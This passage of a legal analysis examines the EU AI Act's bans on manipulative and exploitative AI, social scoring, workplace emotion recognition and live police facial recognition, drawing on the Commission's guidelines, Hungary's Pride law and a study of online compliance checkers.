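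The provider's best defence would be that the second condition is not met. A chatbot that gave bad fitness advice by mistake would not have exploited any weakness, and the provider could call the error a hallucination. But the Commission is least willing to accept that excuse in sensitive areas such as health.

The Commission's two examples of companion apps are harder to tell apart. Both imitate human traits and use emotional cues to attract users. The app in paragraph 88 makes users emotionally dependent and encourages addiction-like behaviour, with potential harms that include suicidal behaviour. The app in paragraph 134 also makes users more engaged, but without other manipulative practices that are likely to cause serious harm, unhealthy attachment or dependency, and the Commission treats it as outside the ban. The apps therefore differ in their likely effect on users rather than in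 their human-like design. A provider cannot determine whether its app is banned by reviewing a list of features before launch, and the app's status may change as its users or model change.

*Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) discusses a Belgian man who reportedly took his own life after six weeks of intensive conversations with a chatbot called Eliza, which his widow holds responsible. According to the article, causation would probably be hard to prove because he was already in severe distress. That would be a serious obstacle in a claim for damages over his death, but to apply the ban, an authority would have to show only that the chatbot's techniques were reasonably likely to lead to such harm. Under paragraph 96 of the guidelines, the Commission disregards harm from outside factors that the provider could neither foresee nor control. This defence would be weak for a companion app, because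 its provider can expect some users to be depressed.

The article also cites the inquest into the death of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old British girl. The coroner found that she died from self-harm while suffering from depression and the negative effects of what she had seen online. The article calls this a precedent for harm through accumulated content. A British coroner's finding does not bind EU authorities, but it illustrates how an official can recognise online content as a contributing factor alongside illness.

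Other critics object that the ban misses subtler influence. Li, Yi and Chen (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, argue that it covers only intentional manipulation and so overlooks chatbots that flatter users or mislead them with technically correct answers. The guidelines answer the objection about intent, and the case law on accurate but misleading information answers part of the one about chatbots. But Li and colleagues are right that the harm threshold excludes most everyday flattery. Boine (2025), in *The AI Act Manipulation Gap*, calls the provisions "critically under-inclusive" and proposes to define manipulation as "using someone as a means against themselves". The Commission already reads several terms broadly, as Boine recommends, but it cannot remove the Act's requirement of significant harm.

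### Exploiting vulnerabilities

Article 5(1)(b) protects people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability or a specific social or economic situation. It uses the same concepts of material distortion and significant harm but requires no particular technique. Examples include a toy that rewards children for increasingly risky challenges, scams that exploit older people's reduced cognitive capacity, and a therapeutic chatbot that pushes people with mental disabilities to buy expensive medical products. An authority need not show that the system appreciably impaired anyone's ability to make an informed decision. In paragraph 113, the Commission explains that these people's vulnerabilities already reduce that ability. It also calls for a precautionary approach where the risk of significant harm to them is uncertain.

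The third ground covers membership of a vulnerable social or economic group, such as people in extreme poverty or ethnic minorities. It may include temporary situations such as unemployment, heavy debt or migration status. Paragraph 109 excludes loneliness because anyone can experience it, although a system that exploits it may still breach the manipulation ban. The exclusion affects many potential users of companion apps. *Manipulation and the AI Act* cites an EU-wide survey in which 13% of respondents had felt lonely most or all of the time in the previous four weeks. If an app exploits a lonely 40-year-old, the authority must identify a prohibited technique and show impaired decision-making, but it needs to do neither for a lonely 16-year-old because age is a protected ground.

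Targeting ads for predatory loans at poor postcodes can breach the ban, but targeting by phone model generally does not, because owning a certain phone does not place someone in a vulnerable group. Accidental bias against poor people is not automatically exploitation, but it becomes so if the provider or deployer knows of unlawful discrimination and likely significant harm and does not correct the system. *Civil Law Remedies as Tools for Regulatory Guidance and Enforcement* suggests that private lawsuits could spare regulators from deciding in advance when aggressive marketing becomes exploitation. Lawsuits would provide concrete facts, but only after someone is willing to sue.

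### What counts as social scoring

Genicot, in *Scoring the European citizen in the AI era*, traces the social scoring ban to China's Social Credit System, a project announced in 2014 to rate every citizen's behaviour, but notes that public and private bodies score Europeans too. Article 5(1)(c) applies to both sectors. It has three conditions:

1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
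2. The system evaluates or classifies people over a certain period of time, based on their social behaviour or on known, inferred or predicted personal or personality characteristics.
3. The score leads, or can lead, to detrimental or unfavourable treatment that meets at least one of two tests. Either the treatment occurs in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from, or it is unjustified or disproportionate to the behaviour.

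Significant harm is not required. Singling someone out for an extra fraud inspection is already unfavourable treatment.

The Commission uses the *SCHUFA* judgment (C-634/21, 2023) to interpret these conditions. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated the probability that people would repay their debts. The Court of Justice held that this was profiling under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and that producing a score can itself be an automated decision even if another organisation acts on it. The Commission concludes that such profiling may count as evaluation under Article 5(1)(c), and that the ban can apply when one body produces a score and another uses it. The ban can also apply when a human makes the decision, if the AI output plays a sufficiently important role.

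That does not make credit scoring illegal, because the third condition must also be met. The Commission's examples show how much depends on the data:

| Area | Treated as prohibited | Treated as lawful |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud | A welfare agency scores recipients of household allowances using a spouse's nationality, social media behaviour or performance at work | A company checks customers using their transactions and other relevant data |
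| Insurance | An insurer sets life insurance premiums using unrelated spending data from a bank | A car insurer raises premiums in proportion to recorded risky driving |
| Credit | An agency uses unrelated personal characteristics | A lender uses income, expenses and other financial circumstances |

In the welfare example, the agency may look for fraud using relevant data that it lawfully collected, but it may not draw on parts of people's lives that have no apparent connection to their entitlement. The company's fraud check passes the first test because the data come from the service itself or from other objectively relevant sources. It passes the second only if the consequences are proportionate to the fraud. A city fails the second test if it withdraws benefits from residents partly because they returned library books late or volunteered too little.

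Other legislation makes the line fairly clear for credit. The Consumer Credit Directive requires lenders to use relevant financial information and forbids them to obtain information from social networks. A scorecard built on income and late payments is therefore much safer than one that also uses data about the applicant's friends. Yet *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) points to a sizable body of research on credit scoring that uses such data. Lenders must still comply with both the GDPR, whose rules on automated decisions were widened by *SCHUFA*, and the AI Act, which treats credit scoring as high-risk. Arnal (2025) warns that the requirements overlap and sometimes conflict.

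Where no such law specifies the relevant data, the tests are vague. For proportionality, the Commission refers to "general ethical considerations" and principles of social justice, on which authorities will differ. Its examples from refugee camps are also hard to reconcile. The Commission says the ban may apply to a system that monitors residents to predict who will abscond, yet it permits the use of data on their "behavioural compliance" for decisions about resettlement or employment. It considers those data relevant but does not explain why obedience in a camp should affect someone's access to a job. This second example comes close to being a loophole, and CAIDP Europe had urged the Dutch data protection authority to support an unambiguous ban without any.

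The Commission's best answer to this vagueness is paragraph 171, which requires providers and deployers, whether companies or public bodies, to show an inspecting authority that their scoring is legitimate. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator seeks feedback on AI social scoring prohibition* reports that respondents to a Dutch consultation doubted that transparency alone could prevent unfair results. Besides transparency, paragraph 171 requires providers and deployers to show that the data are relevant and lawfully collected, and that any unfavourable treatment is justified and proportionate.

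## Emotion recognition, facial recognition by police and the other biometric bans

Four of the five remaining bans in Article 5(1) concern software that analyses people's faces, voices or other physical traits. The ban on emotion recognition does not mention biometric data, but the Commission interprets it as covering only systems that use such data.

### Why the emotion ban covers only biometric data

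Article 5(1)(f) prohibits AI systems that "infer emotions of a natural person" in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The Commission limits the ban to systems that use biometric data, which excludes software that scans employees' emails for signs of frustration, although the literal wording would cover it. The Commission relies on Article 3(39), which defines an "emotion recognition system" as one that identifies or infers emotions or intentions from biometric data. The Act uses this term in its list of high-risk systems and in its transparency rules, and the Commission gives the ban the same scope for consistency.

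The obvious objection is that the legislature did not use the defined term in the ban, and choosing different words ordinarily suggests a different meaning. A wider ban would also make sense. Workers and students have little power to refuse, so the legislature could sensibly have prohibited more in those two settings than it regulates elsewhere.

Recital 44, which explains the ban, supports the Commission better than the argument from consistency does. It links discrimination and intrusion to systems that infer people's emotions "on the basis of their biometric data", then warns that "such systems" could harm people at work or in education. However, the sentence setting out what to prohibit refers to detecting emotional states in general. One of the recital's reasons, that people from different cultures express emotions differently, also applies to text. The Commission's reading is probably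 better, but an employee whose emails are scanned would have an arguable case against it.

Under that reading, an employer may use AI to infer emotions from what employees write but not from how they type, because typing rhythm is biometric data. The Commission gives the harmless example of software that determines the tone of an article. The same logic would exempt software that scores the mood of staff chat messages from the ban, although Annex III separately lists systems that monitor and evaluate workers as high-risk. The ban covers a broad range of biometric data. Unlike the GDPR, the Act does not require that biometric data make a person identifiable, and the Commission includes heartbeats, brain activity and gait.

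### Emotions at work and in education

The Commission's examples often place very similar uses on opposite sides of the line:

| Setting | Prohibited | Outside the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Call centre | Tracking employees' anger by webcam or voice | Tracking customers' anger by voice |
| Supermarket | Tracking whether staff are happy | Spotting customers who seem about to commit a robbery, if staff are not tracked |
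| Television studio or office | Concluding that an employee is happy or angry | Counting how often a presenter smiles |
| Online exam | Detecting a student's anxiety | Following a student's gaze to catch cheating |
| Language app | Reading learners' emotions when a school requires the app | Reading the emotions of people who use the app on their own |

Physical states such as pain and fatigue are not emotions under recital 18, so an employer may use AI to warn a tired driver to take a break. Boredom counts as an emotion, although the same camera might detect both boredom and fatigue. The Commission says that a company cannot avoid the ban by calling an emotion an "attitude".

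"Workplace" includes recruitment and probation, and the ban protects contractors, trainees and volunteers as well as employees. A company that analyses applicants' facial expressions in video interviews to judge their enthusiasm therefore breaches it. The Commission also says that the ban protects students taking admissions tests.

In a call centre, the employer has to separate the worker's voice from the customer's. The Commission shows some tolerance where a system inevitably captures workers as well, such as security staff at a football stadium. If the system's main purpose is not to monitor workers, it falls outside the ban, but the deployer must use safeguards and ensure that employees suffer no adverse effects.

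The Commission also allows a call centre to analyse an employee's emotions for that person's own training, if the human resources department never sees the results and they have no effect on the employment relationship. Article 5(1)(f) contains no such exception, so a court might not agree with an employer who relies on the Commission's example.

### The medical and safety exceptions

The Commission interprets both exceptions narrowly. Therapeutic use means using medical devices that carry the CE mark, the EU's sign of conformity with product rules. Helping employees or students with autism qualifies, but monitoring general well-being, motivation or job satisfaction does not. A system that detects burnout or depression at work is also prohibited. This is strict, since depression is a medical condition, but an employer who learns of it could use the information against the worker.

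"Safety" means the protection of life and health, so an employer cannot justify emotion recognition as a way to prevent theft. An employer may measure workers' stress where the stress would pose a specific danger, for instance when they handle hazardous chemicals, but may not reuse the data to assess performance. Any use must be strictly necessary, and the employer should first look for a less intrusive alternative. The Commission suggests a written expert opinion as one safeguard.

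This leaves little room for commercial arguments for such technology. The Commission cites a magazine article in which backers of workplace brain scanning promise happier and more productive employees, but says that neither aim is a medical or safety reason. It also cites research that casts doubt on whether facial movements reliably reveal emotions.

### What counts as real-time remote biometric identification

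Article 5(1)(h) prohibits police from scanning crowds for faces as people pass, but only if the use has all of these features:

- The system identifies people by comparing their biometric data with a reference database. Checking that a traveller matches their own passport photo is verification, which the ban does not cover.
- It works remotely, without people's active involvement. Cameras on the ceiling of a metro station meet this condition, while a gate that passengers approach to scan their faces does not. A sign announcing the cameras does not make passers-by active participants.
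- It works in real time, without significant delay. In paragraph 310, the Commission considers a delay significant at least when the person has probably left the place where the system captured their data.
- The place is physical and open to an undetermined number of people, even if they need a ticket. Streets, shops and stadiums qualify, but online spaces, prisons and border checkpoints do not.
- The purpose is law enforcement, by an authority or on its behalf. A shopping centre that looks for shoplifters on its own account falls outside the ban, but one that does so on police instructions breaches it.

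Police may use such a system where strictly necessary for one of three purposes. The first is to search for missing people and for specific victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation. The second is to prevent a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat, present or foreseeable, of a terrorist attack. The third is to find or identify people suspected of a serious crime. The crime must appear in Annex II, which lists 16 categories such as murder, rape and drug trafficking, and carry a maximum sentence of at least four years in the country concerned.

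### The safeguards for live facial recognition

Having a permitted purpose is not enough. The police must also pass through these steps:

1. The member state must have a law that allows the use. Article 5 does not itself authorise anything, and without national legislation even a search for a kidnapped child is illegal. The state must notify the law to the Commission within 30 days of adopting it, and it may impose stricter limits than the Act.
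2. Before deploying the system, the police must assess its impact on fundamental rights, including those of passers-by and people in the reference database. The assessment covers the system's accuracy and any less intrusive alternatives.
3. They must register the system in a non-public section of an EU database. In an emergency they may register it afterwards without undue delay.
4. A court or an independent administrative authority must approve each use in advance and limit it in time, area and the people sought. If the matter is too urgent, police may start first but must request approval within 24 hours. If they don't get it, they must stop immediately and delete the data and results.
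5. After each use, they must notify the market surveillance authority and the national data protection authority. Both report annually to the Commission, which publishes aggregated figures.

Nobody may take a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on a match, and in general two qualified people must confirm it separately.

Switching on facial recognition requires the court's approval, but installing cameras capable of it does not. If police have concrete indications that a terrorist will arrive at a city's main station, they can ask for approval to search for that person there. They cannot run the system permanently on the chance that a wanted person will pass by.

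### A burglar and a protester

In one of the Commission's examples, police investigate several burglaries in a residential area. They create a composite image of the suspect from eyewitness descriptions, pull pictures of similar-looking people from a custody database, and run live facial recognition at several places in the neighbourhood over a weekend. The search is targeted and limited in time and area, but it is illegal because burglary is not among the offences in Annex II. A judge cannot approve the search, and national law cannot add burglary to the list.

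In another example, police look for someone who organised a street protest without notifying the city, an offence punishable by up to six months in prison. They compare recorded footage from street cameras with photographs on social media. Because the comparison is retrospective, Article 5 neither prohibits it nor subjects it to the conditions for live use. It is still a high-risk use, so the Act's requirements for such uses apply, including a fundamental rights impact assessment and registration.

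Article 5 bars police from using facial recognition live to find a burglar but, oddly, allows them to use it afterwards to identify a protester for a minor offence. The Commission seems uneasy about this and questions in a footnote whether the later search would be strictly necessary, as EU data protection law for the police requires. Its example is based on *Glukhin v Russia* (2023), in which the European Court of Human Rights found the use of facial recognition against a protester disproportionate. A use that complies with Article 5 may therefore still be illegal under other laws.

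### Hungary's law on banned assemblies

Hungary has provided the most prominent test of the line between live and retrospective use. On 18 March 2025, its parliament banned assemblies that "depict or promote" homosexuality, including Budapest Pride, and made attending them an infraction punishable by a fine. It also allowed police to use facial recognition for all infractions, including jaywalking. Previously, they could use it only for those punishable by custody.

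EDRi's *New biometric surveillance laws in Hungary violate the prohibition* explains how the matching works. Police send a still image over a direct connection to the Hungarian Institute for Forensic Sciences. The institute's system automatically compares the face with a register built from identity cards, passports, driving licences and other official records, and returns codes for the five closest matches. Officers then decide which match may be the suspect and request the corresponding photographs from the government databases.

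EDRi argues that this counts as real-time use because police could identify a marcher within a very short time. Using still images is not a convincing defence, because the Commission writes in paragraph 312 of the guidelines that the ban may cover an officer who secretly photographs someone and immediately searches a database for the face. Under paragraph 310, the search would be real-time if an officer at Pride sent a frame of police video to the institute while the marcher was still in the street, but not if police processed the footage the next day.

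The argument is weaker where it relies on the Hungarian law itself. EDRi points out that the law does not rule out immediate searches, but Article 5(1)(h) prohibits using a system, not being able to use one. The analysis also assumes that police can open infraction proceedings and connect to the system on the spot. EDRi filed a freedom of information request to confirm this and asked the AI Office to get the technical details from Hungary. The law clearly does not provide the legal basis the Act requires for live use, but proving a breach of the ban requires evidence of what police actually did.

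Hungary could also argue that infractions are not criminal offences, so pursuing them is not law enforcement under the Act. EDRi replies that Hungarian data protection law classes infraction proceedings as law enforcement, and that the Court of Justice considers the nature of an offence and its penalty as well as its national label. Organising a banned assembly is also a crime in Hungary, with a sentence of up to one year, and cameras used to find organisers capture everyone else too. These arguments are persuasive, especially as the Commission counts police action to prevent crime at demonstrations as law enforcement. None of the three exceptions would help Hungary, because attending a Pride march is neither a serious crime nor a threat to life.

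A Commission spokesperson told Euronews (2025) that legality would depend on whether police used the software in real time or afterwards. According to Biometric Update's *Hungary called out for plan to use facial recognition for LGBTQ surveillance*, Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped create the Act, said the Hungarian law appeared to enable real-time surveillance at Pride and so fell under the ban. The Commission said it would examine the plans. A letter quoted in Biometric Update's *Hungary law permitting live facial recognition at outlawed Pride event challenged* urged it to act immediately.

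In November 2025, the Hungarian Helsinki Committee (2025) and two other rights groups reported to a UN expert that organisers of some banned events were under criminal investigation. They also warned that authorities may identify participants in near-real time as well as retrospectively. This warning concerns what the authorities are able to do and is not evidence that they ran a live search at a particular march.

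In April 2026, the Court of Justice ruled against the 2021 child protection law on which the Pride ban relied, finding it discriminatory (Euronews, *Hungary moves to amend controversial child protection law*, 2026). Viktor Orbán's government lost power that spring. On 13 October, parliament voted by 139 to 51 to delete the provisions on depicting and promoting homosexuality (Ellerton, *Hungarian Parliament Votes to Repeal the "Homo-Propaganda" Law*, 2026).

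The deletion removes the main ground for banning Pride, but the power to use facial recognition for every infraction comes from separate acts. Unless parliament changes those acts too, police could use the same system against participants in other banned assemblies. The court ruled on the child protection law, so it did not settle what "real-time" means.

### Arguments for a complete ban

Digital rights groups see Hungary as evidence that the Act's limits on police are too weak. AlgorithmWatch's *Pride With Pride! Stop Mass Surveillance at Pride, Stop Face Recognition Now* calls for a ban on facial recognition in public spaces, without exceptions, and asks member states to introduce it nationally, which the Act allows. The accompanying press release, *Biometric anti-queer hostility in Hungary* (2025), asks the Commission to enforce a full ban across the EU, but the Commission cannot remove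 exceptions that the legislature wrote into Article 5.

The argument for letting police use live facial recognition is based on emergencies. The Commission gives the example of an attacker who kills 12 people at a Christmas market and flees by train. Live facial recognition at the local station and at the trains' destinations could help police follow him, but a complete ban would prevent them from using it. The Commission also sees benefits in crime prediction, particularly for police forces with few resources, although it warns that historical data can reproduce bias.

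Hungary's law did not rely on any of the three exceptions, so it is a better argument for restricting retrospective searches than for abolishing the exceptions. Even a total ban on live use would still allow police to identify the same marchers a day later.

Data protection authorities have already restricted private uses of facial recognition that Article 5 does not prohibit. The Commission says Article 5 allows a shopping centre to use live facial recognition to look for shoplifters, but it also cites a Dutch case in which the data protection authority warned a supermarket against doing this. The French authority objected to facial recognition at a football club's entrance. A business that consulted only the Commission's examples of practices that are not prohibited could easily break the GDPR.

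### Crime prediction, face scraping and biometric categorisation

The Commission limits each of the other three bans. The ban on crime prediction in point (d) applies only if a prediction about an individual rests solely on profiling or personality traits. Police may therefore predict where burglaries are likely, or use AI to help assess a suspect whom objective, verifiable facts already link to a crime. Point (e) covers the indiscriminate collection of facial images for recognition databases, but not a search for pictures of one person or a collection used only to train AI models without identifying anyone. Point (g) covers only the sensitive traits it lists, such as race and religion, and it permits labelling lawfully acquired biometric data, for example to correct bias. The Commission also permits sorting people by skin colour, which it distinguishes from inferring their race, although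 that distinction would be easy to abuse.

### Online compliance checkers

Small companies may turn to free online tools to check whether a ban applies to them. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 such tools, one of which had an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026. The researchers ran six scenarios, including an employer that uses emotion recognition, through the eight questionnaire-based tools and analysed the 48 resulting reports.

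The reports usually gave a risk level and a list of obligations, but often didn't identify the user's role or exactly what they were assessing. This is a serious weakness in assessing biometric systems, because a company may sell a live identification system that its police customer is forbidden to use. The tools also covered the fundamental rights impact assessment less consistently than the rules on risk levels. Tao and colleagues conclude that the tools are suitable only for early orientation and may give users a false sense of compliance. For a shopping centre with facial recognition cameras, a useful tool would at least have to check whether the police had requested the search.
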